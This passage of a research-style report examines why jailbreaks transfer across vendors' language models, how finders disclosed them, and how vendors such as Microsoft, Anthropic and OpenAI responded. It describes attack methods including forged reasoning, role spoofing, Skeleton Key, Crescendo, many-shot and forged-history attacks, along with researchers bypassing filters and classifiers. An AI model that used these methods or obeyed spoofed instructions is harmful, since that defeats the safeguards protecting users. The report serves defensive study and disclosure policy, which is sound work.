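Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments. Attacks that inserted optimised numbers directly into a language model rarely worked on independently developed models, but often worked on other fine-tuned versions of the same small Llama model. Text attacks could transfer much more widely. The researchers optimised text on two models at a time and tested it on 14 others. A single attack could succeed on 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the target.

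This would explain why the image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues built in 2024 worked only on nearly identical models. The models in that study convert images into internal numbers in their own ways, so an image behaves more like a direct change to those numbers than like text.

The theory conflicts less with that of Angell and colleagues than it appears to. Their similarity measure depends on which prompts are close together, and rotating all of a model's internal numbers does not change that. Two models could therefore group prompts the same way but store them differently, and a text jailbreak could still transfer between them.

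### Shared data and copying

Models may behave alike because they learned from the same material. Gupta and colleagues point out that modern models all train on some approximation of the entire internet. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which separately trained image-recognition models tended to learn the same fragile patterns from their data.

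Some models also learn directly from other models' answers. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's, which may be why the attack Zou and colleagues optimised on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. The imitation experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests that training one model on another's answers, even harmless ones, can make the two vulnerable to more of the same jailbreaks.

If shared material is the main cause, closely related models should share the most weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) supports this for models that outsiders build by fine-tuning a public one. The researchers used the internal activity of Llama 2 7B Chat to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version not used to build the predictor.

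In a more controlled comparison, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tested them on another model. The average transfer ratio was 0.994 for models that shared a base model, 0.931 for those trained separately with the same recipe, and 0.918 for those trained with different recipes. Sharing a base model therefore increased transfer, but most of the transfer did not depend on it. All these models came from one research project, and competing companies' models may differ more.

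Commercial models from the same developer don't reliably share more weaknesses than models from different developers. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) sorted prompts into 625 kinds and compared which kinds worked on three Anthropic models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On a scale where 1 means identical weaknesses, the overlap between the Meta and Mistral models was 0.69. The overlap between Anthropic models was 0.48 to 0.55, no higher than their overlap with the Meta and Mistral models.

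How well a model resists attacks also affects whether jailbreaks transfer to it. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on Qwen 2.5 14B succeeded 50.2% of the time on a small Llama model but only 41.9% of the time on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is from the same family as the 14B model. Developers disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to check how much of the transfer between commercial models comes from overlap in that data.

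### Shared conversation formats

Markers in the text are supposed to show a chat model which words come from the system message, the user, the model itself or outside material. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify who is speaking largely by style, which the paper calls role confusion. An attacker who imitates a trusted speaker's style can gain some of that speaker's authority, whatever the markers indicate.

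Researchers tested this with user messages that imitated the private reasoning a model writes before it answers. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of harmful requests when testers asked directly or used standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, the success rate was above 80% on three of the models and between 17% and 52% on the other three, which were all from the GPT-5 family.

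The quality of the forged argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Removing the characteristic style but keeping the argument lowered the success rate from 61% to 10%. This is strong evidence that style affected the outcome, though only for OpenAI's models.

Ye and colleagues studied four open-weight models from other developers: OpenAI, Nvidia and Alibaba. They trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whose words it was processing. When text sounded like a user but was marked as tool output, such as a web page, the classifiers still gave a 76% to 88% probability that it came from the user.

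Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, extended the comparison to recent commercial models. In their study of prompt injection, they measured whether models mistook outside material for a user's message. Forgeries that combined a user's style with imitation markers succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model in their main test except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they succeeded 72.5% of the time. In a second test, Claude Opus 5 followed malicious instructions from a tool about as often (29.7%) as those from the user (28.6%).

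The models did not all fail for the same reason. In separate tests of the two cues, misleading style almost never worked on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading style. An attack that combines both cues can therefore work on several vendors' models even if each has a different weakness.

Edelman and colleagues trace the problem to ordinary training conversations, in which style, visible format and the genuine markers almost always point to the same speaker. A model can do well in training by relying on any of them, so it doesn't have to learn to rely on the genuine markers, which an attacker cannot forge. Training a model to resist one misleading cue may also leave it vulnerable to another. When the researchers trained Qwen 3.5 27B to resist misleading style, it improved only slightly against some imitation markers and not at all against its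 own family's format. Training against imitation markers did not improve resistance to misleading style.

The Context Compliance Attack depends on another shared convention, which is that the customer supplies the conversation history. If this explanation is right, the attack will fail wherever the provider stores the conversation itself.

### Do attackers just select what works everywhere?

Attackers try many prompts and publicise the most impressive ones, which could make models look more alike than they are. Suppose five models share no weakness and each prompt has an independent 30% chance of working on each model. About two prompts in a thousand would still work on all five (0.3⁵ = 0.24%). Someone who saw only those two might conclude that the models had a common flaw.

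Selection clearly affects which jailbreaks people find. On the two models where Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks, an expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as a random search. Attacks that nobody has selected for transfer seem to work on fewer models. In *APort Vault*, about half of the successful attacks worked against only one model.

Chance and selection alone cannot explain the overlap in *Manifold of Failure*, which counts failures across a whole grid of prompts. Of the 625 kinds of prompt, 28 worked on all five models. If the models had failed independently at the average rate, the expected number would be less than one. The published counts leave out 136 kinds, too few to reverse the conclusion. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) also cites research finding that when two models from different vendors both get a case wrong, they give the same wrong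 answer most of the time.

Even a large overlap in models' failures doesn't show its cause, because some harmful requests may be easier to get any model to answer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found this problem when comparing different defences for a single model. The correlation between two defences' failures was typically between 0.49 and 0.65, but two runs of the same attack with no defence had a correlation of 0.62, so the correlation between defences doesn't by itself show a shared weakness. Studies of several vendors' models need a similar baseline before attributing overlapping failures to shared representations or training.

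### Which explanation fits which case?

The matches in this table are inferences from how each attack works and where it failed. No experiment has tested all the explanations against one another on these cases.

| Case | Best-fitting explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Shared training aims | Learning from examples in the prompt conflicts with refusing |
| Crescendo | Shared training aims | Continuing the conversation consistently conflicts with refusing |
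| Skeleton Key | Shared training aims and conversation formats | The attack asks the model to follow new rules, and GPT-4 accepted them only in a system message |
| Context Compliance Attack | Shared conversation formats | The attacker must be able to supply the history |
| Policy Puppetry | Shared conversation formats | Text that resembles policy appears to gain authority |
| Zou and colleagues' optimised text | Similar responses to text, possibly through copying | It transferred between vendors, and worked especially well on GPT-3.5 |
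| Schaeffer and colleagues' images | Different internal workings | They transferred only between nearly identical models |

Many-shot jailbreaking is the hardest to classify. Ye and colleagues argue that it uses role confusion, since its invented exchanges imitate the model's own earlier answers. However, harmless and even meaningless text also worked in tests by Kim and colleagues. This result fits mismatched generalisation better, because safety training may include few very long prompts.

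### Will transfer fade as models improve?

Wei and colleagues expected larger models to remain vulnerable because more computing power does not remove a conflict between training aims, and safety training must also cover each new ability. Goldstein and colleagues reported supporting evidence from three sizes of Llama 3.1, in which the larger models were less safe when harmful requests were encoded.

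Angell and colleagues, like Gupta and colleagues, cite a hypothesis that models' representations become more alike as the models grow. If that is right, and shared representations help jailbreaks transfer, a jailbreak developed on one advanced model could become more likely to work on another.

Weaknesses in conversation formats may be easier to fix. Edelman and colleagues accept that future training could eliminate the forgeries they studied, but they expect new variants to get around it. They also built a detector that uses the model's internal activity to judge who appears to be speaking, then compares that with the true source, which the service always knows. It outperformed classifiers trained on examples of the attacks, but it cannot detect attacks that don't impersonate anyone.

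Results from 2026 suggest that attacks do not necessarily transfer better to more capable models. In *JailBound*, attacks developed on an open-weight Qwen model transferred least to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with Google's Gemini models in the middle. Similarly, Timm and colleagues failed to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models.

These results are compatible with shared representations, because Angell and colleagues measured how well one model's results predict which jailbreaks will work on another, not how many will. Two advanced models could be most vulnerable to the same prompts even if one developer's safeguards stop nearly all of them. Wei and colleagues argued that safeguards have to be as capable as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot interpret a request cannot detect that it is harmful. If they are right, the amount of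 transfer that remains will depend on whether each developer's safeguards remain as capable as its models.

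## How were other developers told?

Most of the people who found well-known cross-vendor jailbreaks say they warned the affected companies before publishing, but few say when. Only one public record, an April 2025 notice from the CERT Coordination Center, gives notification dates for individual companies. In the other cases where the timing can be estimated, the warning came between a few days and about three months before publication.

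In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the affected developer privately and allows it time to act before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Microsoft (2026) calls this the industry standard in a complaint about six flaws that became public without anyone telling the company first. Microsoft says the aim is to let developers update their services before criminals get working attack code.

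| Jailbreak and publication date | Finder | Told before publication | Channel | Notice | Detail published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text, 27 July 2023 | Carnegie Mellon University and Center for AI Safety researchers | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and, by one account, Meta | Not known | A few days at most | Method, code and some attack texts |
| Many-shot jailbreaking, 2 April 2024 | Anthropic and outside collaborators | Academics and competing companies, names not known | Confidential briefings | Not known | Method, results and sample demonstrations |
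| Crescendo, April 2024 | Microsoft researchers | OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft itself | Direct reports | About three months | Method and example conversations, and later the automated tool |
| Skeleton Key, 26 June 2024 | Microsoft | The affected developers | Not known | Not known, probably under 13 weeks | Method, an example and a version for testers |
| Encoded requests, 2025 | Researchers led from the University of Oxford | Affected companies, names not known | The companies' disclosure programmes | Not known | Method and working prompts |
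| Policy Puppetry, 24 April 2025 | HiddenLayer | Not known | Not known | Not known | Method and complete templates |
| "Inception" and a second jailbreak, 25 April 2025 | David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle | Seven companies; Microsoft not known | CERT Coordination Center | 50, 38 or 17 days | General descriptions only |

### The 2023 attack

The researchers who built the optimised-text attack gave the shortest known warning. Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times on Thursday 27 July, the day the paper came out, that they had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week. A few days is long enough to block particular texts, but hardly long enough to retrain a model. The researchers seem to have expected only blocking, since they predicted on the website for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that some of the exact texts would stop working because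 they had told the companies.

The researchers published some of their attack texts and, according to Metz, held back others to limit misuse. Holding some back offered little protection, because they also released the code, which anyone with the necessary skills could use to generate new attack texts.

Accounts differ on whether Meta received a warning. Metz names three companies, and the researchers' website mentions only the companies hosting the closed models. The AI Safety Newsletter, published by the Center for AI Safety, where one of the researchers worked, also lists Meta.

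### Warnings from one developer to another

Crescendo is the best-documented case of one developer warning its rivals. Russinovich and colleagues reported it to their employer, Microsoft, and to OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. They confirmed receipt, in some cases by contacting several people at the same company. They gave each company worked examples and the program that automates the attack, which Microsoft later released publicly.

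The researchers then waited three months, and no company complained or asked for more time. They give no dates, but the paper appeared in April 2024, so the reports probably went out around January.

Anthropic's account of many-shot jailbreaking is much vaguer. In the company's blog post, Anil and colleagues say they had confidentially shared the details with many researchers at universities and competing companies, and that they hoped to make such sharing normal among developers. They don't name the companies or give a date. The attack had worked on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic briefed all three.

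Some developers may have learned of these jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers. The forum says in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published, but it doesn't specify which ones. It describes these contacts as briefings on lessons from members' publications, so some may have taken place after the jailbreaks were public.

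Microsoft says only that it shared its Skeleton Key research with the affected developers before publication. They had less than 13 weeks' notice if Microsoft reported the attack after testing began in April, and less than nine if it waited until testing ended in May.

Before the June post, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft had briefly covered the attack in a public talk at the company's Build conference, under the name "Master Key". Microsoft doesn't say whether the other developers knew about it by then.

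### The Oxford timeline

Goldstein and colleagues end their paper on encoded requests with a short timeline. They began in May 2023 and failed against the models of the time. In late October or early November 2024, they found that most of the newer models were vulnerable. They say they then promptly told the affected companies, through the companies' disclosure programmes, to give them time to fix the problem.

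The timeline leaves out the dates of those reports and the names of the companies, so readers can't tell how much notice each company had. It also doesn't fit the rest of the paper. Goldstein and colleagues date their experiments to late November and early December 2024, but the systems they defeated include an Anthropic classifier that, by their own account, the company released in January 2025. They must have run at least that test later, and the timeline doesn't mention a separate report about it. But Anthropic had invited the public to attack the classifier, so it was expecting attempts.

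The companies may also have learned little from a private report. Goldstein and colleagues credit another team with releasing a similar attack in October 2024, shortly before they discovered their own. When two teams find the same weakness independently, one can publish while the other is still waiting for developers to respond.

### The gap in the Policy Puppetry record

McCauley and colleagues don't mention any contact with developers, but that doesn't prove that HiddenLayer gave no warning.

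HiddenLayer has a general policy on reporting flaws to other firms. Under its undated *Responsible disclosure policy*, it publishes 60 days after discovering a flaw or receiving a report of one, with a possible 30-day extension. If a developer doesn't acknowledge the warning within 15 days, HiddenLayer publishes after 45 days. It may publish sooner if it considers the potential harm severe, but promises to make reasonable efforts to contact the developer.

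Even if HiddenLayer followed this policy in April 2025, the developers may have had less than 60 days' notice, because the period starts when HiddenLayer learns of the flaw, not when it tells the developer. The policy is written for software vulnerabilities in general, and it is unclear whether the company applies it to jailbreaks.

### The CERT/CC case

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is based at Carnegie Mellon University and sponsored by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It receives reports of software flaws, contacts the affected companies and publishes notices. In the machine-readable version of its note on the two jailbreaks, CERT/CC classifies itself as a "coordinator", an intermediary between the people who find flaws and the companies.

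CERT/CC published the note, VU#667211, on 25 April 2025. David Kuzsmar reported the first jailbreak, which he named "Inception" and which exploits models' tendency to continue a fictional scenario. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which exploits their tendency to discuss how they should not answer. According to CERT/CC, Inception affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service, and the second jailbreak affected all of these except Meta AI.

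The note lists when CERT/CC notified each company:

| Company | Date notified in 2025 | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 |
| Google | 6 March | 50 |
| Mistral | 6 March | 50 |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 |
| X | 8 April | 17 |
| Microsoft | Not listed | Not known |

CERT/CC doesn't explain why Meta and X heard later. It may have learned only later that their services were affected, or struggled to find the right contact. Stranger still, the note names Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks but has no entry for Microsoft. CERT/CC may have contacted Microsoft without recording it, or Microsoft may have heard from someone else.

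The note also doesn't record when Kuzsmar and Liddle approached CERT/CC, or whether they had contacted the companies first. It gives one notification date per company for two jailbreaks from two people, so a company may have learned of one later than the other.

CERT/CC published far less detail than HiddenLayer, describing each technique in a few sentences and including no prompts. It rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but considered the shared weakness a greater risk, since a determined attacker could use it against many services. It also warned that criminals could hide their activity behind a legitimate AI service.

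### Why a shared flaw is harder to coordinate

Someone who finds a cross-vendor jailbreak needs a working contact at every affected company, and each company must decide for itself whether the jailbreak is a flaw, how serious it is and what to do about it. When a flaw affects only one product, the finder has one company to contact, and that company can repair the flaw and agree on a publication date with the finder.

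Companies may not respond to reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an earlier case in which Boucher and colleagues found that one hidden-text attack worked on several commercial language systems. Boucher's team received little response to its reports, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

Timing is also harder, because everyone has to wait for the last company to hear or the slowest to act. To give every company on its list 50 days' notice, CERT/CC would have had to wait for X until 28 May, 33 days later than it published. It kept to a single date instead, which gave X about a third of the notice that OpenAI and Google had.

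A longer wait also makes a leak more likely, as does telling more companies. If each of eight companies had an independent 5% chance of leaking the details, for example, the chance of at least one leak would be 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). Even a very long wait can't protect copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't patch them.

Competition also makes disclosure harder. Anthropic and Microsoft both sell AI services that compete with those of the firms they warned. To give a rival a useful warning, a company may have to share a working attack, and it may also reveal a weakness in its own products. The rival has to trust that the company isn't exaggerating the problem.

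The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies will stop sharing information if they fear legal liability, penalties from regulators or a competitive disadvantage. Uncertainty about what the law allows them to share makes this worse, and antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. The Forum warns governments against automatically requiring companies to report a problem to a regulator once they have told another company about it, because companies would then share less.

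### Bug bounties and disclosure programmes

Someone outside these companies can report a jailbreak through a vulnerability disclosure programme, which sets out how to report flaws and often offers some legal protection. A bug bounty programme also pays for reports. Both normally cover one company's products, so reporting a jailbreak to OpenAI does not alert Google. In its post on Crescendo, Microsoft advises people who find a vulnerability to follow the disclosure practices of the platform's owner. For a jailbreak that affects eight companies, that could mean filing a separate report with each one under its own rules.

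Many companies also have no suitable programme for reporting jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% had a policy that explicitly addressed AI security. Policies that addressed particular AI flaws usually accepted reports of prompt injection (71%) but seldom of jailbreaks (27%). Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore find that some of those companies don't count it as a reportable flaw.

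These figures cover the whole industry, including makers of coding assistants and data-science tools, so they don't describe the largest developers specifically. Piao and colleagues found that companies that provide models were more likely than others to state which AI reports they accept, but a clear policy can still exclude jailbreaks.

Of the finders in the first table, only Goldstein and colleagues say they used the companies' disclosure programmes. They don't say how the companies handled the reports or whether any paid a reward. Kuzsmar and Liddle are the only finders in the table known to have reported through CERT/CC, which can notify many companies on a finder's behalf.

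### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Developers now have a private channel to warn one another. On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from advanced AI. The six companies that have taken part so far are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agreement covers weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), threats from particular attackers, and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum keeps the scope narrow, focusing on national security and public safety, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons would qualify, but one that only makes a chatbot swear probably would not.

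The agreement limits what a recipient can do with the information, to make sharing between rivals less risky. A recipient may use a rival's report to strengthen its safeguards, test its models, train them to close a known safety gap or prepare for an incident, but only for safety and security purposes. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

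The biggest limitation is that some affected companies are not Forum members. Of the eight companies whose services appear in the CERT/CC note, five belong to the Forum, but DeepSeek, Mistral and X do not. Skeleton Key also worked on a model from Cohere, and Policy Puppetry on one from Alibaba, and neither company is among the six participants. A warning shared only within the Forum would not reach any of these outside companies. Independent finders cannot rely on the agreement either, because it covers sharing between members.

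About a year after the announcement, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could have both legitimate and dangerous uses. In May 2026, it said that the shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

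The Forum has an interest in presenting its programme as a success, and these reports omit how many jailbreaks the members shared, which ones they were and how quickly the warnings arrived. Some secrecy is unavoidable in a confidential system, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether members used the agreement to warn one another about Policy Puppetry or Inception. The Forum plans to test sharing with other leading AI developers and is exploring how to include governments.

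## What did vendors do about the reports?

Vendors' responses to jailbreak reports ranged from silence to new defences, and few companies published enough for outsiders to judge whether a fix worked. Anthropic is the main exception. Its classifiers stopped most attacks in its own tests, but they covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Silence and dispute

The April 2025 note by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) on two cross-vendor jailbreaks lists seven companies. Only DeepSeek replied, three weeks after CERT/CC notified it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X gave no statement.

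DeepSeek disputed how serious the problem was. The example it received seems to have shown the model revealing its system message and internal settings, but DeepSeek replied that these were hallucinations. It therefore considered the attack a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak. That label is misleading, because DeepSeek accepted in its reply that the attack bypassed its restrictions, and the note also lists DeepSeek among the affected services. The label probably reflects DeepSeek's view that a jailbreak is not a vulnerability. The note lists the other six companies as "Unknown".

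Elsewhere in the note, CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the list contains only one statement and describes no changes. Some companies may have replied privately, including Microsoft, which has no entry in the list. If CERT/CC is right, at least some companies had changed something by 29 April, when it last revised the note, but readers can't tell which companies, what they changed or whether anyone tested the result. Companies without a statement may also have acted, since a vendor can block a prompt without announcing it.

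Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025), at Ben-Gurion University, got a similar response when they reported the universal jailbreak described in *Dark LLMs*. They had built it from a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier, and it worked on nearly all the models they tested. They contacted several leading providers, both directly and through bug bounty programmes. Several never answered, and others replied that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bounties and suggested other channels. The researchers don't name the companies, so readers can't compare their account with a vendor's.

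### Filters around the model

After discovering Skeleton Key in 2024, Microsoft used Prompt Shields, a filter that detects and blocks jailbreak attempts, to protect the models it managed on its Azure cloud platform. It also updated the software behind its own AI products, including Copilot, but did not say what it changed.

Prompt Shields was on by default for models that Microsoft hosted as a service from its Azure catalogue. Customers could adjust its strictness, and Microsoft recommended the most restrictive setting. It also advised customers to filter outputs, monitor for repeated abuse, and write system messages telling the model to resist attempts to weaken its rules. Unlike the filters and monitoring, system messages rely on the same model that the attack manipulates.

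Prompt Shields, the Azure filter, protects only people who use a model through Azure. Anyone could download Llama 3 70B, one of the seven models on which Skeleton Key worked, and run it without the filter. Customers who bought access to Claude 3 Opus directly from Anthropic depended on whatever Anthropic had done. Microsoft did not report how the other developers responded. It also did not publish how often Prompt Shields caught Skeleton Key or blocked harmless prompts.

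### Changes to the interface

Some jailbreaks rely on a feature that the vendor can remove. One such feature lets a customer write the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Developers use it to get answers in a fixed format, while attackers use it to make the model appear to have already agreed to a harmful request.

Anthropic removed this feature from Claude 4.6 and later models. The restriction applies whether developers reach Claude through Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for a tool for building AI agents. Restrictions that differ between platforms leave gaps. For example, Trend Micro found that Microsoft's Azure accepted forged replies for GPT-4o that OpenAI's own API blocked.

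The change also broke legitimate software. Agno had to alter its tool because some requests were failing silently. *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a June 2026 complaint on a Google forum, reported that more than 70% of requests were failing. Agno describes the change only as a compatibility problem, so its note is not evidence that Anthropic was responding to a jailbreak report.

According to the error message in the forum complaint, a conversation must end with a user's message. This rule stops customers from writing the start of the model's next reply, but they can still forge earlier replies, as the Context Compliance Attack does. On its support site, Anthropic describes a further restriction for some accounts and models. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns that reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer sends back with the next message. The API now returns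 an error if the customer has edited anything before one of those blocks.

That check resembles the signed conversation histories that Microsoft had recommended. However, a request will still go through if the customer drops the affected blocks, so the check doesn't seem to prevent someone from inventing a history without such blocks.

Changes to an API can't protect open-weight models. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis point out that several hosting companies also let customers write the start of the model's reply.

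### Why retraining tends to fix known examples

Retraining changes the model itself, so it can help even without a filter. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 to resist many-shot jailbreaking. Retraining is difficult because the same examples can teach a model either a narrow lesson or a broad one.

Suppose a developer finds that a model gives forbidden instructions when the request is part of a hospital drama, and trains the model to refuse 1,000 such prompts. The model could get all 1,000 right either by recognising the forbidden request in any story or by refusing anything that resembles a hospital drama. If it has learned only to refuse hospital dramas, an attacker can succeed by moving the story to a pirate ship. The developer can add pirate stories to the training, but attackers can always invent another setting.

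*MULTIVERSE* (2024) tested this kind of variation by generating jailbreaks with different scenarios, places, times and characters. The jailbreaks succeeded more than 85% of the time on three sets of requests. The paper attributes this to safety training that concentrates on the real world and neglects invented ones. The result fits that explanation, but a fictional setting may also work by disguising the request.

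Retraining also leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so a new variant of a jailbreak only has to get past the refusal. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that models absorb harmful information from their original training text and that teaching a model to refuse does not explicitly remove it. Reliably deleting selected knowledge from a trained model is still an unsolved problem.

### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

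A classifier can block a harmful answer even when the main model complies with the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Their chemical-weapons example permits content explaining high-school chemistry but not content about acquiring restricted chemicals.

A model without safety training then wrote sample requests and answers in each category. The researchers varied these samples through translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreak methods, and used them to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. To cover a new threat, they could rewrite the list and generate more samples. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that probability passes a threshold.

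The best-known results come from two versions of this system. Human testers attacked one of them, a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten questions about weapons. Anthropic estimates that 183 of them were active and that they spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product.

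The practical version of the classifiers increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, though it wrongly refused chemistry questions more often than general traffic. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the jailbreak success rate was 86% without the classifiers and under 5% with them. The human testers had not attacked this version, so their thousands of hours of testing are not direct evidence of its strength.

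The results against the prototype are still encouraging. The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they sounded harmless or by getting very long answers that earned points through length. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful strategies. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

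Later attacks were more successful. Goldstein and colleagues defeated an Anthropic classifier, and in Anthropic's own further testing of the two-classifier design, testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates.

### The 2026 replacement

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by scattering it among harmless text, or get an answer past the output classifier by having the model disguise it. These attacks usually made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Anthropic's researchers expected attackers to find versions that reduced the model's capability less.

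The replacement judges the answer together with the question, which makes disguises harder to find but costs more. To reduce the cost, the researchers check every conversation with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of the model's internal numbers at one token, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant. A higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful. During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a refusal. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter Google model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

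If the probe's score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also scores the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic compared four designs. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if the jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

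| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that sees question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

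Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last design, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. If the earlier design added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one would add less than 1%.

The evidence for better protection is weaker because testers found few jailbreaks. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate for the design that uses a small classifier followed by a larger one, that chance would have been 48%, so the difference between those two designs could easily be luck. Both percentages assume that the queries are independent, although testers build on their earlier attempts. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, using automated tools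 and considerable effort.

The new design also accounts for little of the apparent drop in refusals. Anthropic contrasts the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but in its own comparison the earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

The systems that Anthropic tested in both papers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't cover scams, hate speech, self-harm, ordinary cybercrime or sexual content, several of which appeared in the tests of Skeleton Key and Policy Puppetry. Anthropic chose weapons because a universal jailbreak could guide a non-expert through the many steps of making one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that OpenAI has used a similar two-stage system for biology, in which a fast filter checks whether a conversation concerns the subject before a second check that takes more compute. A vendor's strongest defence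 may therefore not stop a jailbreak that produces phishing emails.

### A slow response and a narrow fix

The British security company Mindgard has published dates for some of its reports to OpenAI about image generation in ChatGPT. The reports mainly concern one vendor, so they can't show how the industry usually behaves. They do illustrate how a fix can stop a known prompt but miss close variants.

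Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) records that the company told OpenAI on 28 January 2026 about a way to create sexualised images of real and fictitious people. Mindgard published its findings on 19 February. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that Mindgard adjusted the prompt and still got concerning images.

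In May, Mindgard reported that a slightly altered version of a harmless viral prompt made ChatGPT produce graphic violence and sexual imagery, although the prompt did not ask for either. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised violent images*, which relays the BBC's reporting, says that OpenAI first sent an automated reply and that Mindgard easily bypassed its first attempted fix. OpenAI took further action only after the BBC contacted it, when it announced additional safeguards against "this type of prompt". Researchers got past those with small changes too.

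Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* suggests that OpenAI had merely added a simple classifier. Mindgard was judging from outside OpenAI and sells this kind of testing, but its guess is consistent with how small changes defeated each fix. Malwarebytes reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, a text filter acts before ChatGPT generates an image and a second model checks the result. The altered prompt got past both.

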